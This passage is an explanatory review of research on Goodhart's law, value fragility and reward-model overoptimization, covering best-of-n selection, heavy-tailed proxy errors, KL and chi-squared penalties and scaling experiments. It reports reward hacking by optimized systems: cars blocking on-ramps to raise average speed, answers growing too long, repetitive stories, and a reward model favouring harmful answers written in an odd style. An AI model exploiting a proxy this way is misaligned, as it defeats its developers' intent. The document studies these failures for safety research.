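The frontier in Neth's example runs from (4.25, 0) to (0, 4.25), and its worst points are the two ends. So the wrong weights can do as much damage as leaving out y, but only if they are very wrong. A proxy of 2x + y leads to (3.74, 2.74), which loses less than 3 per cent of the best total, and 3x + y loses about 6 per cent. The optimizer gives up y entirely only if the proxy weights x at least 19 times as heavily as y.

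Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that bad proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over proxies. Some evidence suggests that machine learning tends to produce simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. The choice of language could make the probability of a catastrophe arbitrarily high or low.

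### How the parts of value combine

Armstrong's essay models value as a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. Overall value equals the lowest component, so a good future needs all of them. If the programmers forget to include autonomy, the AI leaves it at zero, and overall value is zero however much love and friendship there is.

The loss would be much smaller if the components added up. Suppose the hundred components share a budget like the one in the recommendation example, so their squares add up to at most 100 and none can be negative. The best state sets every component to 1. An optimizer that leaves one out reduces it to zero and raises the other 99 to about 1.005. If overall value is the sum of the components, it falls from 100 to about 99.5, a loss of half a per cent. If overall value is the lowest component, or the product of them all, it falls from 1 to zero.

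So the loss from forgetting one thing in a hundred can be trivial or total, depending on whether the other things can make up for it. Yudkowsky's case is strongest for conscious experience, since friendship and discovery may be worth nothing if nobody experiences them. It is weaker for anything that people would miss but could live well without. Armstrong's model is extreme, as a reader pointed out in the comments. An AI following it would refuse to make all the other components a thousand times better if the lowest one would drop by 0.001 per cent.

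### Values that survive someone else's optimization

Carlsmith's exceptions to value fragility include people whose wants are easy to satisfy and optimizers that care about what others want. Neth's budget example shows how these two exceptions work together. Suppose A controls all the resources and wants as much x as possible, while B cares only about y. If A gives no thought to B, y ends up at 0 and B gets nothing, even if B wanted only one unit. B's modest wants help only if A gives them some weight. A could then satisfy them with little loss, since giving B one unit would lower A's x from 4.25 to 4.17, or less than 2 per cent.

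Now suppose that A cares slightly about B, and values each unit of y that B wants at one ninth of a unit of x. A's best choice is then y = 1. This gives B everything if B wanted only one unit, but only about 24 per cent of the 4.25 units B could have had if B wanted as much as possible. If A's weight on B is less than one nineteenth, B gets nothing in both cases, because A would lose more than it gained by providing even a tiny amount of y. Carlsmith makes the same point about ants. Someone may sincerely wish every ant well and never act on it, because other things always matter more to them. He adds that A also has to know what B wants, without mixing in A's own preferences.

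It also helps if A's wants are limited. If A wants no more than x = 3, nothing drives y to zero, and enough resources remain for 3.58 units of y. The first theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the proxy keeps rising as any feature it includes increases.

Leaving out a feature can still give a good result when the values focus on avoiding harm. Neth notes that the theorem requires the proxy to rise with the features it includes, but doesn't require the true objective to rise with every feature. Suppose the omitted feature is the amount of suffering, and creating suffering uses up resources. The theorem then implies that the optimizer will reduce suffering to its minimum, which is what someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would want.

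The argument reverses if suffering is a by-product of something the optimizer wants, because preventing the suffering then uses up resources. Animal farming is a real example. People want cheap meat and do not aim to make animals suffer, but Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. It adds that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the past few centuries.

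### Is the best future a narrow target?

*No Easy Eutopia*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. The paper argues that this future, which many people would consider about as good as a future could be, could still contain a single flaw that loses most of the value that was possible, perhaps without anyone living there noticing.

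One possible flaw is that the future is too small, since a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system. Another is the treatment of digital minds. People might own them as they now own software, which could be a grave wrong. Or people might give them the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if there is something distinctively important about human values. Theories of well-being may also have conflicting implications for the future. Money, health and education improve people's lives today according to every major theory, but an advanced civilization could build beings that feel constant bliss and have no friendships or knowledge. That future would lose almost everything of value if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. But if only experience matters, a future of rich and varied human lives would waste resources that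 could have produced far more bliss.

These claims depend on how one measures value. MacAskill and Moorhouse set extinction at zero and compare futures using gambles. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, people should prefer a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who would refuse the gamble must, on this definition, value the common-sense utopia at 60 per cent or more of the best future.

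In Neth's example, let (0, 0) stand for extinction. If value is x + y, the corner state (4.25, 0) is as good as a 64 per cent chance of the best state, with extinction otherwise. If value is the sigmoid of x + y, which levels off as x + y grows, the corner state is as good as a 97 per cent chance. Both versions rank all the certain outcomes identically, but the omission loses much only in the first. Someone whose values level off like the sigmoid could be happy with a wide range of futures. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse considered views with and without an upper limit on value, and concluded that it is surprisingly difficult to specify a plausible view that is easy to satisfy.

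Even if they are right, a future that misses the target need not be bad. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against thinking of futures with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren or hollow, because they could still be wildly better than the world today, and all the joy and discovery in them would be real. So *No Easy Eutopia* supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

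### Is an omission a small error?

An omission is a small error under the 2ε bound only if the omitted part adds almost the same value to every outcome the optimizer can reach. In Neth's example, the proxy x leaves out y, which can be anything from 0 to 4.25. Adding a constant to a proxy doesn't change what an optimizer chooses, so we can treat the proxy as x + 2.12, which is never off by more than about 2.12. Under the bound, the loss could then be as much as about 4.25 out of 6.64, and the actual loss is 2.40. If y could vary only between 0 and 0.1, the loss could be at most 0.1.

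Armstrong similarly thinks that values are fragile while people are trying to define them but "reasonably robust" once someone has fully written them out as a function that scores outcomes. This is because a small, bounded error in the scores then does little harm. Leaving out autonomy creates a large error, so it isn't a counterexample to Wentworth's claim about approximations.

But people may be unable to notice such an error in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a proxy that treats the other features correctly matches the true objective exactly as long as the omitted features stay constant. Anyone who tested it under ordinary conditions, where the omitted features hardly change, would find it nearly perfect. The errors would appear only after an optimizer began taking resources away from those features.

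Writing about the work with Cymbalista and colleagues in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, Winter Cross agrees that a limit on the largest error would rule out the worst proxies, but doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit in practice. Changing the proxy in one tiny region of possible outcomes can make the largest error enormous.

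## How does optimization find the cases where a proxy is wrong?

Wentworth's bound requires a limit on a proxy's largest error, but people can usually measure only its average error on a sample of cases. Searching for high scores makes rare errors more common, so a harder search requires the proxy to be more accurate on cases that almost never appear in the sample. Whether this rules out relying on approximations that "generalize well" depends on how the errors are distributed and which outcomes they affect.

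### Choosing the best of n

The simplest model of optimization pressure is best-of-n selection. The optimizer draws n candidates at random, scores each with the proxy v and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more pressure. Developers often do this with language models, where the candidates are different answers to the same question.

Suppose v's absolute error averages δ over random candidates. The absolute errors of n candidates then add up to nδ on average, and the winner's error is one of them, so it averages at most nδ. If the search picks one candidate when another was better, the value lost is at most the sum of those two candidates' errors, so it also averages at most nδ.

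The error can grow this fast. Suppose true values run from 0 to 100, and the proxy is perfect except on one candidate in a million, which has a true value of 0 but a proxy score of 100. The average error is 0.0001.

| Candidates compared | Chance of picking the worthless one | Average error of the pick | Limit nδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 63 | 100 |
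| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | almost 100 | 1,000 |

A test of the proxy on 10,000 random candidates would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no error. That test would be a fair guide to a search over a thousand candidates, but useless for a search over ten million.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact chance that best-of-n picks a given candidate when no two candidates have the same score. It is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a random draw scores no higher than this candidate and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For the worthless candidate, F is 1 and G is 0.999999. F − G is the chance of getting the candidate in a single draw, and Fⁿ − Gⁿ is never more than n(F − G), so best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as a single draw does.

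*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the average squared error, ε², which is closer to what developers minimize when they train a reward model. By the same reasoning as before, the winner's squared error averages at most nε², so its average error is at most √n × ε. The paper proves that some problems reach this bound, apart from logarithmic factors. With a small n, the sample may miss the good answers, and with a large n, selection picks out the proxy's mistakes, so the best n lies in between. Developers may have no way of knowing the best n, especially for an individual question. Even with the best n, the worst-case loss shrinks only as ε to the power of two thirds, so cutting it tenfold requires making ε about 32 times smaller.

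### When harder selection keeps working

These are worst cases, and more selection does not have to do harm. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, the true value u and the error were independent bell curves with the same spread, so on average half of any gain in score was a gain in true value, however hard one selects. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates is worth about 2.3 standard deviations more than an average one, and the best-scoring of a million about 3.4. With a perfect proxy, these figures would be 3.2 and 4.9. The imperfect proxy wastes some effort, but searching further always raises the expected true value.

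*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to cases where u and the error follow bell curves but are not independent. If u has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the share of a gain in score that is real is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With no covariance, this share is one half when the variances are equal and one fifth when the error has four times the variance of u. Progress is slower in the second case but still unlimited. The share is negative only if a + c is negative. In that case, high scores already go with low value among ordinary candidates, so a routine check would expose the problem.

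In this model, the proxy generalizes. The relationship between v and u follows the same straight line even at the extremes, so anyone can learn from ordinary candidates how the proxy will perform there. Among the top scorers, the correlation between v and u shrinks towards zero because their scores are so similar, but their average value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart.

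### Heavy-tailed errors

Bell curves have thin tails, so fewer than one in a hundred of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. A high score is therefore very unlikely to come from luck alone, and the top scorers tend to have some luck and some real value. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example.

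Suppose an option has a score of 10, which is the sum of its true value and the proxy's error. If value and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. If the error instead has a heavy tail, in which an error twice as large is only 16 times as rare, a value of 0 with an error of 10 becomes about 17,000 times as likely as a value of 5 with an error of 5.

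Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), worked out how selecting for a high proxy score affects true value when value and error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail and value has a sufficiently lighter one, then as the required score rises, the expected value of the options that meet it eventually returns to the average of all options, because the selection goes entirely into finding bigger errors. If the error's tail is thinner than exponential and value has no upper limit, expected value rises without limit instead. If both have the same heavy tail, the top score comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, with equal probability.

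"Catastrophic Goodhart" is a strong name for the first result, in which the outcome is no worse than choosing at random. When the proxy's error is independent of the true value, the average outcome can't be worse than that, because a high true value always makes it easier to reach a given score.

Thomas and Kwa apply the model to a plan for alignment research in which an AI writes many proposals and people keep the ones they rate highest. Wentworth disagrees with the researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike about how much easier it is to evaluate such proposals than to write them. If the model is right, the size of the raters' typical mistake matters much less than how often they make an enormous one.

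### From useless to harmful

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection on the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In the strong form, the proxy and the true objective become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so choosing the highest scores tends to select worse outcomes.

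In one model, an option's score is its true value, u, plus an error. The values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Mild selection raises the average value at first, but stronger selection lowers it again. To score at least 2, a worthless option needs an error of at least 2, and a perfect one needs an error of at least 1. When a power-law error exceeds a threshold, the average excess is proportional to that threshold, and in one setting of the model it is two thirds of the threshold. The worthless options that score at least 2 therefore average about 3.3, and the perfect ones about 2.7, so raising the required score removes good options faster than bad ones. The average value of the remaining options falls from 0.64 when the required score is 2 to 0.52 when it is 11, close to the 0.5 of a random option.

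El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for when to stop optimizing. If v and u have a correlation of ρ over all options, the fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). The limit is about the top 48 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious in some cases, including the bell curves above. In another of their examples, where value and error both follow power laws, the rule's limit is the best one in 256, but harm begins only at about the best one in four million.

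El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system. Each item is a number, and users are most satisfied by items close to their own taste, but what they watch gradually shifts what they ask for. The proxy underestimates this shift and is otherwise correct. Over 100,000 random settings of the system, proxy and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true satisfaction was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a true satisfaction of 986, less than 2 per cent of that. The simulation shows how a single wrong assumption about feedback can produce errors that are far from random noise, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer it as evidence about real systems.

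### Are errors independent of value?

Most results about tails assume that a proxy's errors are independent of how good an option is. Thomas and Kwa admit that this is false in practice. Ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to judge, so both value and error vary more among them. But some excellent plans are unusually easy to judge, such as those with a formal proof.

One commenter on their post thought the assumption left out the usual worry, essentially extremal Goodhart. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

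When a proxy's errors depend on true value, making it more accurate on the best options can make it a worse target, even if the errors have thin tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true value, u, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre options, those with u between −1 and 1, have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy is perfect on all other options. If every option had errors of that size, one fifth of any gain in score would be real, and an option with a score of 10 would be worth 2 on average. But because the proxy is perfect on the best options, they can only score 10 if their true value is 10, which is extremely rare. A mediocre option only needs an error of about 9. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore mediocre, and their expected value never rises much above 1, however high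 they score. The limit is 1, rather than the 0 given in the paper, because the better mediocre options need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that optimizing a proxy can be far worse than choosing at random. In their example, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of u, but their tails are heavier for worse outcomes. As selection becomes more intense, the expected value falls without limit. Measuring only the average and variance of the errors, even separately for good and bad outcomes, would not reveal the problem.

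A lighter tail is also not always safer. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case where u is at least 0 and averages 1, and where worse options tend to have larger errors. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x², options that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001 on average. If it falls as 1/x³, a lighter tail, they are worth about 0.000001. Huge errors are rarer in the second case, but they are a stronger sign that the option is bad.

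Whether hard selection helps or harms depends not only on the shape of the error distribution but also on which outcomes get the extreme errors. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a related post from 2024, one reader concluded that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing". That is too strong, since the nδ limit holds with any kind of dependence.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

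Developers know that reward models have errors, so they usually discourage the system from moving too far from its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, but subtract a penalty from the score for KL divergence from the original model, called the reference policy. Each output has a ratio, which is how many times more likely the trained model is to produce it than the reference policy is. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's outputs.

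KL divergence measures changes in probability on a logarithmic scale, so even enormous changes add little to it. For best-of-n selection, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Researchers often treated this formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. With a million candidates, the limit is 12.8, even though selection can make a rare output almost a million times as likely.

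The averaging in KL divergence is a bigger weakness. Suppose the reference policy gets a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. If t is a million, such rewards have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Now suppose a new policy produces one of these high-reward outputs 0.01 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This adds at least 100 to its average reward, but its KL divergence is only about 0.003 because it almost never departs from the reference. If t is a billion, the policy can get the same average reward by departing even less often, and the divergence falls to about 0.000005.

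Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If true value has a light tail, such a policy cannot be much better than the reference policy by that measure. Neither result assumes that true value and error are independent. More hopefully, they also prove that if the two are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

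The first result shows that there are bad policies the penalty hardly discourages, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. Capping the reward would rule out the problem, but it has drawbacks. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

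They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards for random text and for text from a language model looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score too highly. A policy that output the best of this text 1 per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Its KL divergence would be about 13, roughly the same as from picking the best of a million samples. So these reward models did not seem to have the flaw that the theorem describes, although a better search might find it.

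Experiments have found that optimizing such reward models hard eventually lowers true quality, which should not happen if their errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that exploiting them also produces features people dislike.

### Low test error and high regret

A reward model can pass any realistic test of its average error and still lead to a terrible policy when optimized. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) calls this error–regret mismatch. A policy's regret is how much less value it achieves than the best policy, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The paper calls a set of training data safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

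Any data that covers every possible case is safe if the permitted error is small enough, but that error can be very small. For a single decision in one situation, an average error below pL/√2 of the range of rewards is enough, where p is the probability of the rarest case in the data and L is the regret people will accept. If the rarest case is one in a million and the accepted regret is 10 per cent, the limit is about one part in 14 million. Fluri and colleagues show that this limit is within a factor of √2 of the loosest possible one.

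If developers fix the permitted error in advance, many realistic sets of data are unsafe. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model is trained to penalize helpful answers to such requests. But a harmful answer can come in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data will be in that style, so the reward model could give such an answer a very high score with almost no effect on its average error. A system that optimizes the score would then give the harmful answer in that style.

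Adding examples of that style may just move the problem to another style. Suppose the permitted error is 1 per cent and there are 101 styles of harmful answer. Whatever data the developers collect, at least one style must make up less than 1 per cent of it. The reward model can misjudge that whole style and stay within the permitted error, so no set of training data is safe. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty, if the reference policy gives bad answers a low enough probability. A well-behaved starting model can therefore leave the reward model with almost no examples of bad behaviour to learn from.

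These results describe the worst reward model that would pass the test, but they don't measure how likely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests. Their results show that a low test error cannot establish safety without another reason to expect the reward model to generalize well.

### Staying where the proxy works

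*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of the same gap between ordinary and optimized behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes objectives that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

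"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) describes a simulation in which a few self-driving cars help regulate highway traffic. The true objective is to reduce commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars drive as humans do. But a system optimized for average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in human-like driving did not predict the failure.

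Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how bad this can get. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there. Then:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average, over the new policy's choices, of how many times more likely each choice has become, minus 1. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it. The leftover part has weight √(1 − r²), and changing the policy can shift its average by at most √χ².

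For best-of-n selection from a continuous range of scores, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table shows the bound for a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores.

| Candidates compared | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if everything is a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | none | 2.26 |
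| 1,000 | 3.24 | none | 2.92 |

The guarantee is strongest at around ten candidates and is gone by a hundred. Beyond that, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 among ordinary candidates could produce either steady improvement or serious harm, depending on how well it generalizes to the top scorers, which the correlation doesn't measure.

Chi-squared divergence works where KL divergence fails because it averages the change in probability itself, not the logarithm of that change. The policy that pursued a reward of a million has a KL divergence of about 0.003 but a chi-squared divergence of about ten billion. Quantilizers, a proposed design for mild optimization, limit the change in probability even more directly.

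RLHF penalties compare the choices two policies make in the same situation, but small differences in choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to dangerous glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in how often the policies reach each situation. In the traffic simulation, human-like driving had a true reward of −2,280, while the unrestrained optimizer got −57,380. With their penalty, the optimizer got −1,150, not far from the −930 of a system trained on the true reward. KL penalties did almost as well in that simulation, at −1,250. These results use the best strength for each penalty, which people could find only by measuring the true reward.

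Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty to repair best-of-n selection. Their method also draws many candidates, but it chooses one at random, favouring high scores while limiting how much more likely any candidate can become than it was before selection. For a fixed penalty strength, drawing more candidates does not weaken the guarantee.

Such methods are safe because they stay close to what the reference policy already does, which limits how much they can improve on it. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can fully avoid this trade-off if it has only samples from the reference policy, their probabilities and their proxy scores. Suppose a better policy's outputs are, on average, C times more likely under that policy than under the reference policy. In the worst case, any method falls short of the better policy by at least a quarter of √C × ε, where ε is the proxy's typical error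 on ordinary outputs. If C is a million, the loss can be 250 times ε. A better guarantee would require knowing how the proxy behaves on outputs that the reference policy almost never produces.

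## What happens when learned objectives are optimized hard?

Theory alone can't settle whether optimizing hard for a good proxy helps or harms, so researchers have optimized proxies and measured the true objective separately. Performance on the true objective usually rises at first, then levels off or declines. Larger and better-trained reward models tend to raise the peak and delay the decline, but they have not reliably prevented it.

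### A reward model in place of people

Measuring true quality with human raters is expensive because it takes many ratings at every level of optimization pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true objective u. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It compared pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model was a proxy v. The researchers then optimized the language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

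They applied pressure in two ways, by best-of-n selection with up to 60,000 candidates and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Simple formulas fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gain in gold score is:

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

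The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The decline is slow as n increases, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at 100 candidates, the whole gain would be lost at about 5 million. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a developer can pass the peak and continue into the decline just by training for longer.

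The constants α and β correspond roughly to two kinds of error. Gao and colleagues attribute the limit on α to regressional Goodhart, which makes some of the proxy's apparent gain false from the first steps. Bell-curve noise alone would never make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as optimization moves the answers away from the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to prefer length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

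Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher, but β did not reach zero. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all improved with more data beyond that. The size of the language model being optimized made surprisingly little difference, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameter models peaking at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping optimization earlier.

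The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want, so these experiments miss any mistakes it shares with the models trained on its labels. They show what happens when a small model imitates a larger one imperfectly, which is probably the easier part of the problem.

### Do better reward models remove the turning point?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much extra data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached as the number of answers varied. This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, repeating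 the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take a total of about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fitted some of the data almost as well, and on that curve it would take 150 million.

They also prove that, in a simplified model, the data limits the possible gain no matter how a proxy is trained on it. The proof makes the very pessimistic assumption that comparisons provide no information about answers that don't appear in them. Real reward models do generalize to new answers, but their peaks grew just as slowly.

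A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will hold up when other models are trained against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two short stories is better, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, and others, which were more accurate at every size, wrote out their reasoning first. The judges were then used to train story-writing models for about 460 steps. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Their ratings then fell by an average of 60 points from the peak to the final step, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges.

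A writer trained with one reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. Another writer, trained with a version of that judge that had not yet learned from the gold labels, was at 542 by then, so training the judge further led to a higher peak but a lower rating at step 460. In a separate test, a version of a reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a stronger writer than a later version with 82.3 per cent. Making the judge larger helped more consistently. For a writer with 4 billion parameters, replacing a verdict-only judge of 4 billion parameters with one of 14 billion raised the peak from 1,488 to 1,719 on a common scale. Several runs were still at or near their highest rating when training stopped, so it is unclear whether their ratings would have fallen later.

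The gold judge was a verdict-only model, so it may have favoured judges of the same kind. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only story in 42, which is close to chance. They also found that at the peak of one verdict-only run, 94 per cent of the stories began with the same line. The gold judge rated these stories highly, but human readers would probably have grown tired of them.

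One common remedy is to keep retraining the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this, each time collecting gold labels on the newest outputs. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence. The best results came from training the reward model on data from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original version each time. Models that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover. Improvement slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained with every method they tried.

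Retraining adds unfamiliar outputs to the training data, so it depends on someone judging those outputs correctly. In the simulation, the gold model's judgments were correct by definition, but human raters can make mistakes, particularly if optimization produces outputs that mislead them.

Another remedy is to distrust unfamiliar outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this on questions with known answers, so they could measure the true objective exactly, without a gold model. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 candidate answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its error from the reward model's score. The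 table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, hard selection with the reward model eliminated nearly all the correct answers. The penalty prevented much of the damage, even though the network was trained only on GSM8K. But on both of the other tests, choosing the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model, with or without the penalty. The reward model was useful only on the mathematics problems for which typical answers were already mostly right.

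### How many times can true value turn?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that average true value under best-of-n can change direction at most once as n grows. It must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If this holds, a developer who saw true value start to fall after rising would know that further search was pointless.

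The theorem as stated omits a condition it needs, that true value changes direction at most once as proxy score rises. Suppose the only good answers are those with proxy scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1 per cent. An answer picked at random is good 40 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring of 5 answers is good 56 per cent of the time, the highest-scoring of 50 only 5 per cent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 almost always. A trend over one range of sample sizes therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the next range.

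Khalaf and colleagues also built a proxy that was perfect except among its top-scoring answers, where higher scores went to worse answers. Even when the errors were confined to the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers, plain best-of-n did worse at about 50 candidates than a softer method that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers. The highest-scoring of 50 candidates has a 92 per cent chance of falling in the faulty region, which existed before any optimization.

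### Why true reward falls in small environments

Reward models are too complicated for anyone to trace exactly why the true score falls. Karwowski and colleagues studied this in environments small enough to calculate everything, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 situations. They chose a true reward function and an unrelated one at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies ranging from close to distant. As they optimized harder for the proxy, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This shows that a fall is common but not inevitable, though it is not an estimate of how often real systems will fail, because it counts falls of any size and depends on how they drew the proxies.

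They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. Optimization moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then has to slide it along that face.

Suppose a robot has 10 hours a day for two tasks and spends x hours on one and y on the other. The true reward is x + 2y, but the proxy is 2x + y. The robot starts idle and always changes its plan in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

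1. It adds two hours of x for every hour of y until it has no time left, at x = 6.67 and y = 3.33. The true reward rises from 0 to 13.3.
2. It can now raise the proxy only by taking hours from y and giving them to x. It ends at x = 10 and y = 0, where the true reward has fallen to 10.

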